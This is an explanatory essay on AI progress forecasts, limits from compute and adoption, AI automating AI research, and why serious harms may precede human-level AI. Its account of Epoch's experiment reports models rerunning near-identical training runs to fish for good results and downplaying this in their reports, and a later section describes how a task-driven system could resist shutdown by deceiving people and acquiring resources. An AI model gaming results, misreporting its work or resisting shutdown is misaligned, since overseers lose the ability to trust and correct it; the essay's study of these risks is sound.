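Chips need electricity, and grids expand slowly. In November 2026 the International Energy Agency projected that data centres would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, up from about 485 in 2025, with AI facilities accounting for about three quarters of the increase. According to its *World Energy Outlook*, the main obstacles to growth are slow grid connections and shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment. Local opposition also stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a count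 cited by Cunningham and colleagues.

Five more years of 3.3-fold annual growth would multiply the world's AI computing capacity nearly 400 times. The agency's projection allows for far less, so either chips become dozens of times more efficient by 2030 or compute growth slows.

Slower growth in compute would not stop progress, because researchers also find better algorithms, which get the same ability out of less compute. The estimates that Cunningham and colleagues use show roughly how much each contributes. The Epoch Capabilities Index rises by about 6.5 points each time compute grows 2.7-fold. Compute grows four- to fivefold a year, which adds 9 or 10 points, and algorithms become three times as efficient every year, which adds another 7. The total, 16 or 17 points a year, is close to the 15 that Epoch AI has measured since April 2024.

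If training compute stopped growing tomorrow but algorithms kept improving as before, the index would gain about 7 points a year. By Naam's rule of thumb, the time horizon would double about every eight months instead of every four. A model that completes month-long software tasks 80% of the time would arrive in about spring 2030, two years later than on the faster trend.

That probably overstates the contribution of algorithms, since many improvements help only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Gundlach and others, who found that algorithms for the first stage of training improved by a factor of 2.5 a year at the largest scale but only 1.5 at small scale. A company that could not build bigger models would therefore benefit less from its better ideas.

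### Abilities that are still missing

New employees are often of little use in their first week but valuable after six months. Today's models don't improve like this because they learn little once training ends. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), Patel compared the problem to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written notes. Companies do much the same when they have an agent keep notes for later sessions. Such notes record facts, such as a client's address, better than skills, such as how to handle the client.

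Patel's forecasts have since moved much earlier, largely because of mathematics, where a solver doesn't need to get to know a workplace. It is still unclear whether lasting memory is a small engineering problem or a deep one. The answer matters a great deal for HLMI because many jobs rely largely on knowledge that nobody has written down.

Physical work is a separate gap, and better algorithms alone may not close it, because robots are slow to gather practice with real objects.

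Many researchers doubt that current methods will be enough. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed 475 people for its *Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research* (2025), and 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. About half the respondents to the much smaller Cybernews poll thought AGI would need a breakthrough.

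Neither result means progress will stall. A researcher can believe a breakthrough is necessary and still expect one next year. "Current approaches" also change. Reasoning models were a new method when they began to spread in late 2024, and progress sped up.

### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think AI's effects will take decades to arrive even if the technology improves quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and diffusion, the spread of those products into use. Diffusion can go no faster than people and organisations change their habits, rules and equipment, and it is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They give the example of software from the company Epic that warns hospitals of sepsis. It did well in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds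 of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander and others at the AI Futures Project replied that doctors, lawyers and programmers had taken up chatbots within a couple of years, often without waiting for an employer's approval. They also objected that the argument treats AI as a tool that people must apply, when a sufficiently capable AI could do much of the applying itself. Later that year, in a joint article for the magazine Asterisk, the two camps agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until a strong form of AGI exists, and that such an AGI, if it came soon, would not behave like one.

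The dispute is mostly about when society will feel the effects, because HLMI arrives once a capable machine exists, even if nobody has bought it. Slow adoption could still delay HLMI itself by leaving developers with less money to build it. Cunningham and colleagues expect even minor obstacles to deployment to slow the growth of revenue and therefore of compute. So far, revenue has grown faster than most forecasters expected.

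AI companies adopt AI much faster, since they can change how they work without asking a regulator or a hospital board. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

### How AI could speed up its own development

The AI Futures Project has built a public model of what happens if this continues, starting with coding. The project uses the term *Automated Coder* for an AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for code.

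The first version of the model, from December 2025, predicted when the Automated Coder would arrive by extending the trend in METR's time horizon until it reached a length chosen as long enough to qualify. The AI Futures Project now considers this method weak. Nobody knows which horizon is long enough, or whether any finite one is, and forecasters get very different dates depending on whether they expect the trend to steepen.

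The project now prefers to extrapolate "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the quantity that grows is the uplift minus 1. The simple version of the method is

t = d × log₂((U* − 1) / (U − 1))

where U is the uplift today, U* is the uplift at which the Automated Coder exists, d is the time in which U − 1 doubles, and t is the time left. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, chose an uplift of 2 for mid-2026, a target of 20 and a doubling time of five months. That gives 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in spring 2028.

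The date depends heavily on today's uplift, which nobody has measured well. METR studied programmers and found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2 times, but warned that this was probably too low. Anthropic's engineers, surveyed in April 2026, estimated their own speed-up at four times, which is probably too high. The formula gives spring 2029 for an uplift of 1.2 and summer 2027 for an uplift of 4.

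The full model also uses the revenue of the leading AI company as a third yardstick. All three yardsticks gave Kokotajlo almost the same date, which he takes as a reason for confidence. Their agreement is a weak reason, because the same person guessed the inputs to all three, and the project admits that its forecasters may have favoured numbers that confirmed what they already thought.

Once AI does the coding, a company can write more experiments than its chips can run. Progress then depends on research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and drawing the right conclusions from them. The model assumes that AI's taste improves as the AI becomes more capable. An AI with better taste finds better algorithms with the same chips, and those algorithms make it more capable, which improves its taste again.

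This loop can fade because good ideas get harder to find. It can also accelerate if improvements in taste are large enough that each doubling of research speed takes less time than the one before, which the project calls a taste-only singularity. In mid-2026 the project began accounting for the time needed to train each new model, which made the fastest scenarios less likely.

The forecasts have shifted considerably within one year. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. A few months later, another forecaster, Brendan Halstead, gave the Automated Coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. He had lowered the model's figures of 70% and nearly 90% because he thought they were too confident. With Kokotajlo's assumptions from August, the model's median for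 superintelligence was mid-2030.

After METR published its investigation at Anthropic, the project brought its dates forward again. It now thinks that AI capable of automating all AI research is more likely than not in 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance somewhat under 50% and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a possibility.

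All these forecasts assume that development goes as fast as the technology allows, with no government or company holding it back.

### Would scarce compute cap the gain?

Sceptics of a runaway loop argue that chips would limit it, because an AI company that suddenly had a million excellent engineers would still have the same number of chips. Researchers can't know whether a new training method works until they test it, and testing takes compute. In 2024, OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development compute for experiments and other work outside the final training runs.

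Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, make the general point with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If AI makes a fraction p of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the whole job gets faster by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI makes half of the research process 100 times as fast, the whole process becomes only about twice as fast. If AI speeds up 90% of it by the same factor, the gain is about ninefold. Nobody knows what share of research AI speeds up, and that share changes as AI improves.

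Cunningham and colleagues turned the dispute into a number that companies could measure. They asked how much a model must help with research for progress to keep accelerating without extra people or chips. In their data, research effort and the efficiency of algorithms both tripled every year, which suggests that effort must grow in proportion to efficiency just to keep the pace constant. Gaining one point on the Epoch index takes algorithms about 15% more efficient. So for progress to keep accelerating, a model that is one point better must raise research effort by more than 15%.

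They estimate the actual figure at about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when nobody could show that AI sped up engineers at all. If engineers are now four times as fast, that is a compound gain of about 9% per point. The true figure is probably lower, because the fourfold estimate comes from the engineers themselves and engineering is only part of research. But the figure is an average over a period in which each new model seems to have helped more than the last, so it is a poor guide to the next few models.

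The effect can also be real but short-lived. Suppose a training run has two parts that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts that part's compute to almost nothing, the run still needs about half as much compute as before, and AI can't reduce it further. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt.

They also doubt that a speed-up would reach every skill. AI could become extremely good at the tasks that make algorithms more efficient, most of which a computer can score, and improve much more slowly at everything else. The speed-up could continue for years without producing an AI that can do a plumber's job. But they accept that the gains could spread to other skills, since an AI that is very good at research might find a way for models to learn on the job.

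### What happens when AI does AI research

The argument depends on research taste, because a researcher who picks better experiments gets more out of the same chips. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured research taste directly with eight new research problems that were kept secret, such as choosing the best training data from a huge pile of web pages. The model under test only proposed experiments and interpreted the results. A second AI, the same in every run, wrote the code, so the tested model's programming skill could not affect the outcome.

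Twenty-four human experts attempted the same problems under the same rules, and models are compared with the best human attempt on each. Every attempt had 40 hours on one powerful chip. A model that matches the best human result in 20 hours instead of 40 scores 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a margin of error from about 1.2 to 4.4. An average run cost $282, while a human run cost $9,123. The best model's score has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

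When Jaffe and Sherburn ignored compute and looked only at the quality of the final answer, they found no acceleration, only the same doubling every 14 to 15 months since 2023. Models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from luck. In the best human runs, the experts measured how much results varied by chance before they trusted any of them, which Claude Fable 5.1 seldom did.

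The researchers also found no truly new component in the models' 540 final submissions, many of which combined or modified published methods, or in about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs. The human experts invented nothing either, so this is weaker evidence against AI than it looks. A week's work on a well-defined problem may not leave much room for invention.

Putting the TasteVal trend into the AI Futures Project's model raises the chance of a taste-only singularity from 51% to 88% and moves the median date of superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation. The model had assumed that taste doubles about every 8 points on the Epoch index. The TasteVal estimate is 4.6 points, but its margin of error runs from 3.1 to 8.8, so TasteVal's eight secret problems can't rule out the old assumption.

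The same trend helps answer the argument about chips. Better taste acts like extra experimental compute, and Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that each point on the Epoch index is worth about 15% more. If AI directed every experiment and no money went to human researchers, adding this effect to the help that Cunningham and colleagues counted would make the loop self-sustaining for most of their range of estimates. If people still take a third of the budget, the loop sustains itself only under favourable assumptions, and not at all once experiments cost more than about 30% of the total.

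TasteVal gives the researcher a problem and a score to improve, but most research starts with neither. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of the problems, Claude Opus 5.0's result fell by about half, from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few problems the drop could be due to chance.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, went further and gave an agent only a question. They took the questions from two unpublished AI papers, allowed the agent six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing time for experiments, and asked the researchers who wrote the papers to review the results. The agent did all the engineering without help. These reviewers rejected both results, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

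The agents had sensible ideas but abandoned the ambitious ones within ten hours, based on evidence from tiny or artificial data sets. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, they added caveats and carried on. They ignored rules about page limits and how long to explore, and stopped with hours left and more than half of the budget unused. A repeat of one project with a different company's model failed in nearly all the same ways.

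Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Kapoor and Narayanan, who both worked on the study, acknowledge that they are well-known sceptics of explosive progress. But the agent in both projects ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and the same model scored 0.84 on TasteVal, not far short of the best human expert. The most likely reason for the gap is that TasteVal, unlike the projects, defined success in advance.

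Epoch AI's experiment falls between the two. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to invent a training method as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent method developed by humans in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models had never seen the paper on that method and had no internet access. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time and a score to beat.

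GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% on a generous reading that ignores how much its method slowed training. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good one. Fable 5 wrote that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned it only in passing in its report. A company using these agents would have to check all their claims, which would use up some of the time they save.

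Newer models did better, but their training data probably included the paper. GPT-6 Astra even searched the code it was given for the method's initials. It still fell short of the original, so part of the difficulty must be in carrying out an idea as well as having one.

Models' ability to judge research ideas is harder to measure because experts disagree about which ideas are good. Anthropic built a test called TASTE from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and estimates that human researchers agree with the test's answers only about 77% of the time. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (November 2026) covers another test of open-ended research, in which five models missed the target on 25 machine-learning problems that required them to devise their own experiments and measures of success.

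In *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty compare AI research to an orchard where AI is quickly clearing the low branches, which are the easier improvements. In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, people came up with the deeper ideas, including a new training algorithm called Muon that cut the time by 21% in one step. AI's contributions have been more like careful tuning. If most of the remaining improvements are hard to find, the present burst of progress will fade unless AI learns to find them. Newer models may already be better at this, since the ones in these experiments are one or two generations old.

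### Slowing down on purpose

Some people who work at AI companies take the possibility of a runaway loop seriously. In July 2026, 1,224 of them signed a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz reproduces the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

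Dario Amodei of Anthropic did so that September in "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed putting independent evaluators inside the companies, then coordinating among laboratories in democratic countries, and eventually including China. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support, but President Trump refused and China's leadership dismissed the plan as a "Cold War playbook".

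On 30 November Anthropic, acting alone, delayed the start of pretraining for its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and its alignment work. It also promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research into more capable ones. The wait interrupts the feedback loop directly, since a model cannot speed up work on the next one during those 14 days. Amodei wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every frontier company.

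The AI Futures Project put the six-week training delay into its model. Its median estimate was that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days. The effect is probably this small because Anthropic's smaller experiments and its rivals' work continue in the meantime.

Outsiders also have to take the delay largely on trust. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical post on the blog Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the new one. It adds that Anthropic alone decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day rule. The post concedes that the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement carries legal risk.

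Deliberate slowing could matter far more if every leading company slowed at once and someone could verify it. Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's strategy works against this, because a company that races to superintelligence to set a good example gives its competitors a reason to race too.

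## Why would serious problems come before human-level AI?

Software doesn't need every human skill to help shoot down an airliner, refuse someone a loan or take over half of someone's job. AI can't yet do everything a person can, and may not for decades, but the models already in use can cause problems like these. Slowing down work on the next models wouldn't prevent that.

### Where the claim comes from

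In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit whose president is Max Tegmark, published *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter calling for research to make AI beneficial as well as more capable. The letter has 11,251 signatures. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) listed the research they had in mind in a paper of the same title, which first appeared in *AI Magazine* in 2015.

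Their short-term list begins with the economy: which jobs machines will take over, in what order, and what governments could do about unemployment and inequality. It continues with law and ethics, such as who is liable when a driverless car crashes and whether lethal autonomous weapons can comply with humanitarian law. The last part concerns software that behaves as intended, and it divides the ways of failing into four:

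- *Verification* asks whether the engineers built the system correctly, according to its specification.
- *Validity* asks whether they built the right system, since a specification can itself be wrong.
- *Security* is about keeping unauthorised people from manipulating the system.
- *Control* is about whether people can still correct the system once it is running.

The paper's example of a validity failure is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. It empties its container onto the floor and cleans up the same dirt again and again. The robot meets its specification, but the specification should have been to keep the floor clean.

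The long-term list deals with machines that learn as broadly as people and surpass them at most cognitive tasks. Russell and his co-authors argued that the chance of building such machines was high enough to justify modest research, just as a small risk of fire justifies home insurance, but they didn't claim that such machines were likely. The list uses the same four headings, from verification to control, so they evidently saw many of the later problems as harder and more serious versions of the early ones.

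Tegmark turned the agenda into a prediction in *Life 3.0*. The blogger 9oelm's *Full summary of Life 3.0* (2023) reports his claim that "long before AI reaches human level for all skills" it will raise issues involving bugs, laws, weapons and jobs. Tegmark's third chapter gives each of the four its own heading, whereas the paper had listed weapons under law and ethics. Most of the book is about what comes later. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Tegmark's Book of Foom* on the blog Overcoming Bias, takes its core to be a future "singularity", and a reviewer for Diplomatic Courier thought the near-term analysis was perhaps its weakest part.

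### The argument and its premises

Neither the paper nor the book sets out the argument formally, but their examples suggest four premises.

1. The harm a system can do depends on its skill at the task in hand, on the authority and scale people give it, and on how far they rely on it. It doesn't depend on how many other things the system can do.
2. AI gains skills unevenly, so it becomes very good at some tasks while it still fails at others.
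3. Companies and governments deploy a system once it is useful on average, without waiting until it is reliable in every case.
4. Laws, professions and schools take years to adjust.

If all of these hold, powerful systems with serious weaknesses will be at work under outdated rules before any machine has every human skill.

**Skill, authority and reliance.** The best evidence for the first premise predates modern AI. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a passenger jet, and killed all 290 people on board. Tegmark blames a confusing display as well as human haste. The ship's Aegis system tracked aircraft, but its screen didn't automatically show which were civilian or which were climbing. When the crew checked the approaching plane, the system reported "descending" because it had reassigned the plane's tracking number to a distant aircraft. The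 captain believed an Iranian fighter was diving at the ship and approved the shot.

In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real attack would involve more than five and told his commanders it was a false alarm. A satellite had misidentified sunlight reflected from clouds as rocket engines. Both machines were narrow and gave false information, but only the captain relied on his. Two incidents can't establish how often this happens, but they show that a machine without general intelligence can lead people to mass killing or close to it.

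A simple formula shows why better skill doesn't always mean less harm. If a system makes N decisions, gets a share e of them wrong, and people catch a share c of the errors, the number of errors that stand is

N × e × (1 − c)

Suppose clerks decide 100,000 benefit claims a year and get 5% wrong, and supervisors catch 80% of the mistakes. That leaves 1,000 wrong decisions. Software then replaces the clerks and gets only 2% wrong, but the supervisors come to trust it and catch just 20% of its mistakes. That leaves 1,600 wrong decisions, when there would have been 400 if the supervisors had stayed as alert as before. If the software is so cheap that the agency uses it for ten times as many decisions, the 1,600 becomes 16,000. So the first premise is consistent with some uses of AI being harmless, but it implies that no one can identify them from accuracy alone.

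**Uneven skills.** The gap between AI's scores in mathematics and in long professional assignments strongly supports the second premise. Unevenness alone doesn't make dangerous skills come early, but hacking probably will come early because it is easy to train. A computer can check whether a break-in worked about as easily as whether a proof is valid. In 2025, models did much better in hacking contests than forecasters had expected. It is much harder to score whether a model notices that an instruction makes no sense, so models may become skilled before they become cautious. Problems that depend on dexterous robots should come later, because robots are still clumsy.

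**Deployment.** Companies often have good reasons to release a system before it is reliable. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that a developer that slows down to invest in safety bears the full competitive disadvantage, while most of the benefit goes to others. Even hospitals, which are cautious buyers, installed the sepsis software that missed two thirds of cases.

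Liability can reverse the incentive. Russell and his co-authors imagine driverless cars that halve the roughly 40,000 deaths a year on American roads. The manufacturers might then receive "not 20,000 thank-you notes, but 20,000 lawsuits". Because they would pay for the deaths their cars caused and earn nothing for those they prevented, they might keep cars far safer than human drivers off the road. The third premise is therefore weaker where the law makes the deployer pay for failures than where someone else bears the cost.

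Institutions have been slow to set rules for AI. Aviation and medicine have mandatory standards, enforcement and liability rules, but Saeri and colleagues consider the equivalents for AI "nascent or absent". Governments can discuss AI quickly, but discussion doesn't settle who is liable when a system fails. Britain held an AI Safety Summit in November 2023, about a year after ChatGPT's release, and according to *Big bang, low bar*, AI's risk to humanity's survival had by then come up in the White House and 10 Downing Street.

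Suppose a law takes two years to draft and bring into force. If the time horizon of AI agents doubles every seven months, they will be completing tasks 11 times as long when the law takes effect as when drafting began. If it doubles every four months, the tasks will be 64 times as long. This premise depends more on the pace of progress than the others do. If AI stalled for ten years, legislators and professional bodies could catch up, and the problems that followed would probably be milder.

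### Is AI different from other technologies?

Factory robots, cars and aircraft have all killed people, and explaining those deaths takes no theory about machines that match humans. Physics Today's *The dangerous allure of advanced AI* recounts a case from *Life 3.0*, the death in 1979 of a Ford worker struck on the head by a robotic arm. The 2015 paper describes AI as "like any powerful new technology" in bringing both benefits and pitfalls. If the argument shows only that AI can cause harm as other technologies do, it is true but uninteresting.

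Much of this objection is right, since testing, standards and liability made aircraft and medicines safer and could do the same for many uses of AI. But a fault in one type of aircraft endangers the people in and under those aircraft, while one AI model can be used in banks, hospitals and armies at the same time. Saeri and colleagues note that a single model can enable cyberattacks, generate disinformation and speed up weapons development. A flaw in such a model is a problem for several regulators, each of whom sees only part of it. A safeguard added to the model, however, also protects people in all those fields.

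Failures of modern AI models are also harder to explain, which makes it harder for engineers to prevent the next one. Investigators could trace the false report in the *Vincennes* disaster to a reassigned number, but often nobody can say why a modern model gave a particular answer. Undark's *In ‘Life 3.0,’ Max Tegmark Explores a Robotic Utopia — or Dystopia* quotes Tegmark's example of convicted defendants who ask for the reason and learn only that the system had been trained on a lot of data.

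### Problems that may need general ability

Some of the most serious problems may not come before human-level AI. The end of paid work is the clearest example, because it requires machines that can do practically every job. A narrow system can cut wages or eliminate a profession, but the people it displaces can look for work that machines still do badly. *We Need to Recognize How Profoundly Different The AGI Future Will Be* (Am I Stronger Yet?) compares this to a rocket, which falls back to Earth if it reaches 99% of orbital speed but can explore the solar system if it is slightly more powerful. If the comparison is sound, evidence about partial automation isn't enough to predict what full automation would do.

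It is less clear whether a permanent loss of control over AI would come before human-level AI. Russell and his co-authors discuss it in their long-term list. A system that picks whatever actions best complete its task has a reason to avoid being switched off, because that would stop it from finishing. To resist permanently, it would need to plan far ahead, deceive people, and get hold of money or computers. That takes a broad range of abilities, but not every human skill. It wouldn't need to know how to fix a sink, for example. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) argues that AI could threaten humanity's survival without being human-level, general or superintelligent.

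AI may also cause serious problems indirectly. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political harms of existing systems can worsen other threats to humanity's survival. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, who co-wrote it, said in 2023 that AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks" (quoted in PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*). The paper describes how this could happen but doesn't estimate how likely it is, and is presented as a first step.

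So some serious problems can arise without human-level AI. But ending paid work would require something close to it, and a permanent loss of control would probably require abilities well beyond a narrow system's.

### If there is no single moment of "human level"

Uneven progress could also make it true almost by definition that serious problems come before human-level AI. Tegmark treats intelligence as a range of abilities rather than a single number, so machines pass people at different tasks in different years. HLMI exists only once they have done so at every task. If the last one is a manual trade that machines don't master until late in the century, almost everything AI does until then happens "before human-level AI".

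A more informative version of the claim is that serious problems come from AI that still fails at many things an ordinary person does easily. Anyone can check this against an incident by looking at what the system could and couldn't do at the time, without forecasting any dates. The claim can also hold even if the early forecasts are right. If minimal AGI arrives before 2028, as Legg thinks is probable, then Tegmark's "long before" is wrong for that definition, but a disaster caused by a narrow system in 2025 would still have come first.

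### What 272 specialists expect by 2030

Saeri and colleagues asked 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries how bad the harms from AI would be over the next five years. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed them all.

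The experts considered 24 kinds of risk. For each risk in their own field, they divided 100 points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic outcomes included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to democracy or rights on the scale of a civilisation. The experts did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are, then assuming that they take practical, cost-effective precautions.

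With no new precautions, the average probability of catastrophe by late 2030 was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With precautions, five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power. None of the 24 fell below 5%.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, no new precautions | With practical precautions |
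|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or self-copying | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI that pursues unintended goals | About 17% | 9% |
| Races between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

These numbers are high, and there are good reasons to discount them. The threshold is low, since $100 billion is less than a thousandth of a year's world output, and a loss of that size counts even if nobody dies. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, where a catastrophe had to kill about 800 million people, the estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. Some of the survey's participants volunteered, and of the 826 invited people the researchers can track, only 20% took part. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk probably worry about it more than most. Between 34 and 163 people rated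 each risk, and all of them had chosen it as an area of their own expertise.

The panelists are not trained forecasters either, and experts in past tournaments gave extreme outcomes higher odds than superforecasters did. The experts may still be right, because superforecasters have predicted AI's recent progress less accurately than experts have.

Readers also can't add the 18 figures together. If each risk had a 10% chance and they were all independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

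1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

If the same few events accounted for all of these risks, the combined chance could be as low as 21.5%, the figure for the most likely risk alone. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask about the combined chance, and they warn against inferring it.

The study also did not include a question about when human-level AI would arrive. If it arrives in 2042, the AI Impacts survey's median forecast for HLMI, a catastrophe by 2030 would come well before it. But some of the experts may expect AGI by 2030 and have that in mind when they worry about dangerous capabilities. The study is therefore good evidence that many specialists expect serious trouble soon, but weaker evidence that they expect it from systems with large gaps in their skills.

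Its most useful result may be that the experts rated users and the general public as the most vulnerable, and general-purpose AI developers and governments as the most responsible for preventing harm. This supports the third premise, since the people who decide when to release a system are mostly not the people it would hurt.

### Does one worry crowd out the other?

Many researchers who study the present harms of AI object to discussing human-level AI at all. Baum (2016), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quoted Kate Crawford of Microsoft calling the focus on superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists".

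The quarrel became public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Its letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The four responded on 31 March in a statement on the website of Gebru's research institute, DAIR (2023). They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but objected that it focused on imaginary "powerful digital minds" and ignored harms already under way: the exploitation of workers, the taking of data, the flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. Mitchell told Reuters (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*), "Ignoring active harms right now is a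 privilege that some of us don't have." The four also argued that describing AI as an agent shifts responsibility away from the people who build it, where it belongs.

The two sides disagree less about which problems are serious than this exchange suggests. Two of the four authors' complaints, concentration of power and false information, were among the five most severe risks in the Delphi study.

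Some people who study long-term risks make the reverse complaint, saying that those risks dwarf present ones. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people equals 80 million expected deaths, more than almost any present harm could cause. The argument depends on whether anybody can know that the chance is 1% and not a millionth of that. The computer scientist Andrew Ng compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

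Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, think the labels "near-term" and "long-term" cause much of the trouble because they mix up four separate questions. Researchers can differ over whether to study current or far more advanced systems, immediate or distant effects, well-understood or speculative problems, and harms of every size or only extreme ones. A study of how today's software might lock in inequality for generations would fit neither label, because it concerns current systems and distant effects. Prunkl and Whittlestone think researchers have neglected such combinations. Tegmark's claim is another, since it concerns limited systems and possibly extreme harm.

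The confusion also makes people argue past each other. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Nick Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence with a survey in which experts didn't expect it soon, but Bostrom's argument didn't depend on that. They actually disagreed about whether work done now could help.

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) argue in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* that people who focus on AI's present harms and people who focus on its distant future can't easily ignore each other. The rules, research habits and partnerships that people set up for present problems could shape how they handle later ones, so those who care about the distant future have a stake in today's disputes. Those who study today's harms could use the forecasts and contingency plans of those who study the distant future.

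Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of the question of whether one worry displaces the other. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total, all in the United States except for 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read headlines about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

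Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of AI's capacity to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12, though the second of those increases could be due to chance. One result in the second experiment suggested that existential headlines distract people from immediate harms. People who had read them rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The third and largest experiment found no such drop. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

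The experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about bias or job losses, at least not right away. They provide little evidence about money and political time, which much of the complaint is about. A person can worry about two things at once, but a research grant goes to one project, and a parliamentary committee can hold only so many hearings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) raises the same reservation about the study and calls the question contested. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can obscure documented harms.

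The British House of Lords said that fears of an AI apocalypse were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The article itself argues that neither side of this debate pays enough attention to poorer countries.

Talking about present harms may even be a better way to interest the public in AI's risks than talking about extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs, relationships or mental health raised concern more than those about extinction. The researchers work for advocacy and campaign groups, which have an interest in finding messages that move people. Concern about jobs also won't necessarily lead people to support measures against losing control of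 AI.

The two camps may be able to support the same policies without agreeing on which harms matter most. *Bridging the gap* recommends what lawyers call an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support one measure for different reasons. Someone worried about biased hiring software and someone worried about uncontrollable agents could both support a rule that outside evaluators must test a model before its release. Such an agreement is harder to reach when a regulator with ten inspectors must decide what they should look at first.

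## What happens when unreliable AI is given real work?

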